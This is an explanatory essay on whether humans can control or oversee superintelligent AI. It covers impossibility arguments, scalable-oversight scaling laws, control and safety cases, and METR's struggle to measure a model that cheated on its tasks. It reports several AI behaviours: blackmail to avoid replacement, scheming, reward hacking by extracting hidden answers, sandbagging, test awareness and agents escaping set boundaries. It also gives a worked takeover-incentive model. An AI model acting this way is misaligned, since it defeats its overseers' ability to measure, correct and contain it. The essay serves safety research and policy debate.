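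The more a self-driving car relies on its own judgement, the less its passenger decides. Yampolskiy argues that people who stay in charge of an AI can give it contradictory or malicious orders, while putting the AI in charge takes control away from people. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety. This is a very high standard. By the same reasoning, nobody safely controls an ordinary car, because a driver can crash it on purpose. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He accepts that people may achieve "Safer AI", but never AI that is 100 per cent safe. By his standard, a developer who cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would still have failed, even though most people would welcome the reduction.

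The formal proof covers much less than his conclusion. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list it as not fully rigorous and as holding under "degenerate conditions". It rules out perfect explicit control by using orders that refer to themselves, such as "Disobey this order", which no machine can follow. They point out that the same proof applies to controlling people, and even to controlling oneself. Yet an army can be under control even though no soldier could obey that order. The paper leaves open whether implicit, aligned or delegated control is possible.

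Another result in their survey rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. So no test can identify every harmful program in advance without ever making a mistake. But a cautious tester can avoid approving any harmful program by rejecting everything it can't prove safe, although it will also reject many harmless programs. Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. The theorem leaves open whether a cautious tester could ever approve a useful superintelligence.

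The argument from prediction has a similar gap. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can check that each one is legal, which is enough to enforce the rules, though not to win. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect but useful predictions.

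A company that promised perfect control of a superintelligence would therefore be promising too much, but the theorems are little help in judging a promise of low risk. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who admitted that whenever he had called something impossible, he had meant only "I can't see any way to do that". Most other arguments against control are of this kind. They may be correct, but new ideas or evidence could overturn them.

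### Aguirre's five requirements

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, made the case for closing the gates to superintelligence. His later essay *Control Inversion*, which Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* announces, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built them. He thinks meaningful human control requires five things:

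1. People can understand the system.
2. They can change its goals.
3. They can set boundaries on its behaviour.
4. They can override its decisions.
5. They can shut it down in an emergency.

He gives three arguments that people could not meet these requirements. One is that control sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he expects them to lose that contest whatever restrictions they start with. Another is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might think so quickly, and with such complexity, that human control would be impossible or meaningless. He compares this to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive worked for a week, almost a year would pass at the company. Even completely loyal staff would have to make nearly every decision themselves.

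Finally, he expects three pressures to weaken any controls that engineers devise: companies and countries are racing one another, businesses save money by delegating more to machines, and AI systems may spread by themselves.

The slow executive is the most useful of these ideas because it doesn't depend on a hostile AI. But someone who can't make every decision may still have some control. Shareholders don't run the companies they own, yet they can hire auditors, replace the board and limit what managers spend. The slow executive could also forbid certain actions in advance, but would need somebody faster to enforce the ban and a reason to trust that enforcer.

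Aguirre allows that controlled superintelligence may be technically possible if developers expand a system's abilities gradually and with extreme care, and use mathematical proof to verify how it behaves. But he thinks the industry would have to reverse its present priorities almost completely to do this. So his argument is mainly against the way companies are building AI now.

### How much control developers have now

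Developers don't meet all five of these requirements even with existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, says in its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that developers "grow" modern AIs through automated training instead of designing them line by line. In 2025 xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. According to MIRI, engineers can only patch such faults by trial and error, with little insight into the cause.

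The memo also says that a model's friendly manner doesn't show that it will behave well in other situations. It adds that models have resorted to blackmail in artificial tests to avoid being replaced, that more capable models have schemed and deceived more often, and that models sometimes behave better because they notice they are being tested.

These points mostly concern whether developers understand their models and can shape their goals. Developers are better at stopping a model once they decide to. OpenAI's agents got past the boundaries it had set in 2026, but the company could still end all use of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Several of the memo's examples also involve models from 2024 and 2025 that companies have since replaced, and failing to control those doesn't prove that control is impossible.

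It does make optimism about controlling much stronger systems harder to justify, especially optimism about shutting them down. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that researchers have proved both that people can interrupt an intelligent agent and that they can't, depending on what the researchers assumed about the agent.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a 1956 principle from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gives a more exact way to describe the mismatch between people and a superintelligence. The law is roughly that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances to deal with.

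Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can affect a machine and its operator has three possible responses. In the simplest form of the law, a given response leads to a different result for each disturbance, so the operator can't reduce the number of possible results below 12 ÷ 3, or four. To keep the machine at a single desired result whichever disturbance occurs, the operator would need 12 responses.

Ashby's law of requisite variety requires a controller to have different responses only for differences that call for them. The law isn't directly about intelligence, so it does not by itself rule out controlling a superintelligence that could do a vast number of things people haven't prepared for. A locked door stops burglars with a thousand different plans, as long as every plan requires going through that door. Cutting the power turns many kinds of misbehaviour into the same result, a stopped machine.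 People can also give an AI fewer tools, which reduces the number of things it can do, or increase their own range of responses by using other machines and institutions.

The door and the switch fail if the AI finds something to do that they don't cover, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes more capable. Stopping the AI also means losing whatever it was useful for.

Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for control. Their measure of variety counts both how often a controller can step in and how much power it has, so an off switch that nobody can reach in time adds nothing. But they think humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. For example, a country with large food reserves and farms that can run without computers could withstand some disruption from an AI it couldn't stop.

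Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as proven for perfect information and infinite speed. Real overseers have neither.

### Measuring oversight across a gap

Other dangerous industries must keep risk very low, though not at zero. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note that US nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. They took a first step towards a similar figure for scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

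Their model borrows the Elo ratings that chess players use. They had language models play games in which one acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat the oversight. From the results, they gave each model a separate rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of success is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer succeeds half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it succeeds about once in 11 attempts.

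A model can be better at one role than its general ability would suggest. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the ratings for each role with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. They expected a model's rating to stay flat until it could play the game at all, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once it played perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

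The main experiments used four games in which overseers had to find the secret culprit in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, check computer code for planted faults, or contain an AI in a role-played story. In the debate and the story, greater general ability helped overseers but barely helped their opponents. In Mafia it helped both sides, but overseers more. In the code game it helped opponents more than overseers.

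Oversight could proceed in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each check is easier when the difference in capability is small, but every check has to succeed for the method to work.

Their equations show how these two effects compete. Suppose the task gives an overseer a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, both sides' ratings rise point for point with that ability, and the final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer.

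| Number of steps | Overseer's rating compared with its opponent's | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points lower | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points lower | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points higher | 55% | 16% |

Two steps are best in this example, but they help only a little. If the task gave overseers a 600-point advantage instead, a single step would succeed 64 per cent of the time and three steps 79 per cent. Developers would therefore gain more by finding a form of supervision that strongly favours the overseer than by adding steps to one that doesn't.

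Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. With a gap that size on Chatbot Arena, people would prefer the stronger model's answer in about ten comparisons out of 11. Even with the best number of steps, oversight would succeed in only 13.5 per cent of Mafia games, 10.0 per cent of code checks and 9.4 per cent of the role-played stories. It would succeed in 51.7 per cent of debates, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The rates fall further against stronger systems.

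If real systems behaved like this, a promise to control a system far more capable than its overseers would be worth very little, but the games are much simpler than real supervision. The models attacked because they were told to, and the overseers had no human help. The planted faults were often obvious to humans, so a programmer might have caught some that the models missed. Real attackers could be far more sophisticated than those in the games, and two debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest, but in reality a failure at one step could affect the next. Nobody knows how many points would separate people from a superintelligence.

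They also consider what happens when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round has a 99 per cent chance of success and any failure means losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control after 69 rounds is only about 50 per cent. With one round a month, that takes less than six years. Halving the number of rounds each year would double the time, so governments and companies could reduce the danger by taking such risks less often.

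### Do people already control things more capable than themselves?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has pointed to the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Aleksandr Bowkis answers in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (2025) that people already have some control over states and large companies. These institutions can do things no individual could, including starting a war, yet people have mostly guided them to humanity's benefit.

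Bowkis admits that this control is imperfect, and that people have managed it only by using one powerful body to influence another. For example, states impose sanctions on other states, and the European Union passes laws that bind social media companies. Similarly, people might set AI systems against one another. In a debate between two equally capable models, each would have a reason to expose the other's lies to a human judge.

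The comparison answers Hinton's point, but it isn't very reassuring about superintelligence. States and companies consist of people, who think at human speed and can leak documents or refuse orders. An organisation made up of copies of one AI might have none of these weaknesses. If people use one superintelligence to restrain another, they have to trust the first, or at least prevent the two from cooperating.

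Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than deceiving the judge. Results from Engels and colleagues only partly support this assumption. More capable debaters did not get better at defeating the judge, but across a 400-point capability gap the judge did barely better than chance.

### Limiting a superintelligence's options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that alignment researchers have traditionally been sceptical of boxing an AI because a superintelligence might use strategies that people couldn't anticipate or recognise as it carried them out. He had earlier complained that such pessimism led researchers to neglect limits on an AI's options, even for superintelligence.

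In his model, an AI turns against people when it prefers its best way of doing so to its best cooperative option. People can therefore lower the risk by making an attempt less likely to succeed or cooperation more attractive.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at 20. It will attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If safeguards reduce that chance from 30 to 15 per cent, the AI will cooperate even though people haven't blocked every route. Raising the value of cooperation to 40, perhaps by giving the AI some computing power for its own projects, would make it cooperate even at the original 30 per cent. But if the AI were almost certain of winning, neither change would make much difference. Carlsmith therefore expects both approaches to work best on weaker AIs.

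He thinks people would need superhuman help to reliably block a superintelligence's strategies, either to find dangerous routes beforehand or to spot an attempt in time. They might get it by combining weaker or more specialised AIs that they have good reason to trust. He calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on AIs that might be scheming, because they could cooperate with the system they are supposed to check.

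Without trusted help of this kind, Carlsmith would be very sceptical of any plan that depends on restricting a superintelligence. He thinks that by the time companies build one, they will probably also need a mature science of shaping what AIs want. He defends control as a way to improve the odds, but doesn't expect it to make up for a failure of alignment.

Most control researchers promise even less. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that developers can meet its standard of control without fundamental breakthroughs, but only for "early transformatively useful AIs". Someone could accept this and still agree with Aguirre that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Even this limited control requires developers to know when a model has become too capable for their safeguards, which is hard when nobody can measure exactly what it can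 do.

### Are the alternatives comforting too?

People who think control is impossible often conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought that even a proof of impossibility would help people agree not to build dangerous AI, because nobody wants an AI that works against them.

But believing in a halt can also be comforting. Vinge thought that even if every government were terrified of superintelligence, progress towards it would continue because the military and economic advantages were too great, and a ban would only ensure that someone else built it first. He may have been too pessimistic, since according to MIRI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all voiced support for a coordinated halt. But their support doesn't stop anyone until governments agree on who will inspect the data centres and what will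 happen to a country or company that cheats. An unenforceable ban, like Alyeska's plan for an oil spill, would reassure people without protecting them.

A halt avoids the main difficulty in this debate, which is that the overseers of a superintelligence would have to deal with something more capable than themselves. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to deal with people and large buildings. Arguments that people can't control a superintelligence therefore don't show that they can't prevent one from being built.

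In 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became much more intelligent than they are. In Bostrom's terms, this is a form of motivation selection. Hinton had in mind the way a baby can control its mother. A baby can influence her by crying, but it can't override her decisions, and it is safe only as long as she keeps caring about it.

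Comparing AI to a caring mother doesn't explain how to make a machine care or how to check whether it does, though most people find the idea of a mother's care reassuring. Training a chatbot to sound affectionate is much easier than making it care. As MIRI warns, a friendly manner is poor evidence of how a model will behave when it has the opportunity to do harm.

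## Is oversight still useful when nobody can measure what a system can do?

Oversight can prevent harm even when nobody knows exactly how capable a system is. But to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, a company has to estimate what the system could do to get past them, and those estimates have become unreliable.

### Precautions that work without a measurement

Developers of an advanced model are unsure what it can do and what it will try to do when it has the chance. Researchers who defend oversight think this uncertainty is the reason to have safeguards. A developer who knew a model was harmless wouldn't need them, and one who knew it would cause a disaster shouldn't run it.

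A bank doesn't know which of its cashiers might steal, or how cleverly, but it can still require a second signature on large payments and count the cash every evening. These precautions work against many kinds of thief and are little trouble for an honest cashier. Developers who can't measure what a model can do can likewise limit its permissions, watch what it does and keep it off the internet. In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, partly because it can't yet rely on their alignment.

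In his 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak says he expects safety to come from several layers of defence, as in computer security, rather than from a single brilliant idea. He thinks detecting misuse matters even more than preventing it. A criminal can keep asking a model that usually refuses until it gives a dangerous answer, but each attempt is another chance for a monitor to catch him. A monitor can also flag doubtful requests for investigation without turning away the many people who ask for good reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want companies to invest more in control, say many of the techniques already exist.

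Barak compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Airlines took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers will have that long. Developers also can't judge their success by a single outcome such as a safe landing, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways.

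A safeguard that is adequate for one model may be useless against a stronger one, so companies tie their precautions to the capabilities they measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. If the company measures a capability wrongly, it may choose the wrong precautions.

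### One model, three scores

METR, two of whose employees later investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

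In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

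| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may make the model look too weak, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for cheating, although a company that wants to contain a model should be interested in that ability too.

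Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the lowest figure. The highest figure corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The article compares METR to someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots, and who would suspect the scale.

METR's figures had always been rough. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, so the top of the range was nearly five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was eight times the bottom under METR's usual rule and almost 900 times the bottom when METR left the cheating out.

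METR still judged that the model was not much better than the best existing ones at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgement was reasonable, but much less independent than a measurement would have been. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

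### When bad behaviour is reassuring

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI's monitoring had detected incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that the company would also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

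METR's argument depends on how an improvement in behaviour came about, though it may look like a theory that fits any evidence because it allows bad behaviour to be reassuring and good behaviour to be alarming. Fewer incidents are good news if the developer removes the faults in training that reward cheating, but they may mean very little if it repeatedly adjusts the model until its monitor stops raising alarms. METR says that outsiders can't tell which has happened by testing a finished model, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

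Even a test without any cheating can underestimate a model's ability. Testers call this under-elicitation, meaning that they haven't given the model the instructions, tools or time it needs to show its full ability. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any hacking task in a set each time it tries. Testers who allow one attempt per task will see it solve about 20 per cent of them, but an attacker who allows ten attempts per task will see it solve about 89 per cent, if the attempts are independent.

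The model may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this it would have to recognise the test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. This doesn't prove that it held anything back, but testers can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. An international group of scientists, company researchers and officials, meeting in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, called such behaviour a major practical challenge for safety testing.

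Some failures appear only after people start using a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When some employees began using it, it failed in ways that the company's tests before internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. When it reran a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. The company had designed the safeguards after studying such failures, so the rerun is weak evidence of how well they would catch new ones. Still, limited use under supervision had exposed a danger that testing missed.

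### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company therefore didn't have to prove the model was aligned.

Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

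*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months examining the safety case. They checked each step of the argument, looked for ways the model could cause harm and wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, though the company clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

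The reviewers' most important objection concerns human oversight. The model needs exceptional stealth only if ordinary oversight would stop anything less skilful. Google DeepMind believed it would, because oversight had historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. Google DeepMind said in the safety case that this premise rested on threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph without case studies or data, and called it an "intuitive analogy".

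They also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither case involved stealth. In each, someone made a single bad change to a system with wide access, and the ordinary checks didn't stop it.

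Both events were accidents, while Google DeepMind was writing about sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But CrowdStrike's failure shows how much damage one approved change can do, and a saboteur could make a change that looks like an ordinary mistake. Barrett and colleagues add that AI can work faster and on a larger scale than employees, can produce more than people can review, and may repeat the same error everywhere at once. Their objection makes it unsafe to assume that oversight designed for employees will work on AI, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have overcome it.

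The safety case is also circular. The company argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous because human oversight is strong, but it can't know whether oversight is strong enough without knowing how capable the model is. Independent evidence about oversight, such as the share of planted sabotage that reviewers detect, would break the circle.

The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. Google DeepMind also hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. That is hard to prove because nobody has a reliable general test for sandbagging, but without one, a poor score is weaker evidence of inability than it appears.

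Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the argument when it released the model or had published it only as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. They praised its clarity and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They could find those gaps only because the company had published its reasoning.

### What uncertainty does to a catch rate

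Safeguards can be much less effective than expected if tests underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a company's safeguards catch 90 per cent of serious failures if its model is as capable as the tests indicate, but only 30 per cent if the model is more capable. If the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is more capable, the average catch rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 per cent.

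Even 78 per cent is too optimistic if a stronger model also tries to cause more failures. Suppose 100 companies are in this position. At 80 of them, the tests are right and each model tries to cause ten serious failures a year. At the other 20, each model is stronger than the tests showed and tries to cause 50.

| Invented figures for one year | 80 companies with a model as measured | 20 companies with a stronger model | All 100 companies |
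|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures attempted | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Caught | 720 | 300 | 1,020 |
| Not caught | 80 | 700 | 780 |
| Share caught | 90% | 30% | 57% |

The safeguards are worth having, because without them all 1,800 failures would have got through. But a company that believes the 90 per cent figure expects to miss one failure a year, while the average across the 100 companies is nearly eight. About nine-tenths of the missed failures come from the stronger models, which only a fifth of the companies have.

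A company that wants to improve should therefore worry most about its tests being wrong. If every company raised its catch rate against a model of the measured strength from 90 to 99 per cent, the number of missed failures would fall only from 780 to 708. Raising the catch rate against the stronger models from 30 to 60 per cent would cut the number to 480. If better tests exposed 15 of the 20 stronger models and the companies shelved them, only 255 failures would be missed.

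Oversight can also help correct the measurement of what a model can do. A company whose model was as strong as expected would catch nine failures a year, and one whose model was stronger would catch 15. A company that caught many more than it expected would have good reason to test the model again. Catching only a few would be less informative, because the model might be hiding its failures.

A catch rate is most useful when people can repair the damage from the failures that safeguards miss. If any one of ten failures would be irreversible, safeguards that independently catch each with 90 per cent probability have only a 35 per cent chance of catching them all. Imperfect oversight is still better than none, but that doesn't justify running a model that might cause a catastrophe.

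### Margins and layers

Companies can prepare for a more capable model than the one they have measured, just as engineers who are unsure how heavy the traffic on a bridge will be build it to carry more than they expect. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk. In August 2026 it put its strictest controls on its Astra models because they might have reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

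Maintaining a safety margin takes money and time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitors, and many Astra projects had to wait until the company upgraded the systems they ran on. Barak thinks safety may eventually require more computing for monitoring than for the model's own work, which would make monitoring at least five times as expensive as OpenAI's estimate.

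To choose a margin, a company also needs some idea of how wrong its measurement could be. It could prepare for a time horizon of 40 hours, the top of METR's range under its usual rule, instead of 11.3. But nobody can sensibly prepare for a range that reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. When a measurement is that uncertain, the company can only assume the model is too dangerous for ordinary use or look for other evidence.

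A company that uses several safeguards depends less on any one of them. Sam Bowman of Anthropic argued for this approach in the 2025 post *Putting up Bumpers*. OpenAI's November post describes four layers of protection, whose importance changes as a model moves from training to public release. During training, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

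Adding safeguards helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose each of the 100 companies adds two more safeguards, as good as the one it has and independent of it. Against a model as strong as measured, all three together will miss only one failure in a thousand. But against a stronger model, each still misses 70 per cent, so all three together miss about 34 per cent. The share of all failures caught rises from 57 to 81 per cent, a large improvement but far below the 99.9 per cent the companies would expect from their tests.

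The most useful extra layer therefore depends as little as possible on estimates of the model's strength. The researchers who met in Singapore proposed preparing society for failures that companies don't prevent, for example by patching vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Faster patching protects a hospital against many attackers, whether or not anyone has measured the AI they use. The researchers also said that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

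### Making the case before training continues

A company can use a safety case to set out its layers, margins and doubts together. Safety-critical industries used this method before AI developers did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds, one of which is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind made that argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it becomes harder to make as models improve, and developers then have to rely on arguments from alignment or control.

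Researchers have published a possible structure for a safety case based on control, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that nobody has demonstrated one for a powerful and possibly misaligned model. This is a serious gap in the defence of control, because its supporters can cite safeguards that work in particular tests but not a complete argument, backed by evidence, that those safeguards are enough.

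OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new kinds of behaviour.

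卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training AI. The documents making the case for a training run should cover how the company aligns, isolates and monitors the model. A colleague from another team then writes a report attacking that case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time.

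Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's tests continued because nobody had shown that they were dangerous. Under the new guidelines, someone has to show that a training run is safe enough to continue, and a single reviewer who has doubts can stop it. The automatic stop would not have helped in June, though, because OpenAI's on-call team responded to the alarm and let the test continue.

All the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, and the company can change its guidelines, though it says auditors should have enough access to check the argument. Barrett and colleagues needed about four months of one person's full-time work for a single round of comments on a published case, which is a long time for a company competing to release its next model. If outside review takes longer than the company will wait, only the people who wrote the case and their managers will have accepted it.

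### Asking developers to explain their work

A safety case is also of little use if the people who write it don't understand the system they are defending. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Human reviewers in that position are much more limited than a clerk who at least knows what a false invoice looks like.

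Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which test the people instead of the product. Suppose a team has changed how a company trains its models, and AI agents wrote most of the code. Independent auditors study the change and then call in the team at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team has to explain, without help from AI, how the change works, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. Somebody on the team must be able to answer questions about each important part, but no one person has to know everything. The auditors don't expect the team to explain what nobody in the field understands, such as the root causes of a model's behaviour.

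If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team could explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything. The auditors wouldn't have to examine every project to find a widespread problem. If a team doesn't understand 25 per cent of its projects, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the figure is 5 per cent, 17 audits have only a 58 per cent chance, and the auditors would need 90 to reach 99 per cent.

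The audits are only a proposal, and a team that understands its work can still make a bad decision. The audits would also slow research down, partly by design, because a company could develop AI only as fast as its employees could understand it. Their main advantage in this debate is that auditors don't need to know how capable the model is. They check whether the people in charge know what they have built, because approval from people who don't know means very little.

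### Can AI check AI?

People can't read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so companies already use AI to watch AI. In OpenAI's system, automatic classifiers inspect a model's activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which alert people to likely violations. The people who make the final decision therefore see only what these systems select. The researchers in Singapore warned that companies now use AI in safety testing too, and that their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

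Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes a chicken-and-egg problem. An AI capable enough to do important safety research might also be capable enough to do great harm, so people would want evidence that it is aligned before relying on its help. But they want its help to solve alignment. The magazine asked researchers whether they had a standard test for when to trust a model with such work. They knew of no public test, and there was no agreement on what would be good enough.

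Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. He thinks developers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. That would be easier, but trusting the model is still the difficult part. *Transformer* reports that models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are, and a model that helps to train its successor could pass on its blind spots. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, overseers also did badly against much stronger opponents.

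Monitoring is a more modest job than alignment research, and companies can test how well an AI does it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether the usual safeguards catch it. OpenAI says it already has teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolation and reach the internet. If nobody tells the monitors when a test is coming, the company can measure their catch rate instead of estimating it.

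But it is a catch rate against the company's current models, at whatever level of effort they put in. If those models are deliberately underperforming, or if the next one is much stronger, the company will have measured the 90 per cent in the example above but will still have to guess the 30.
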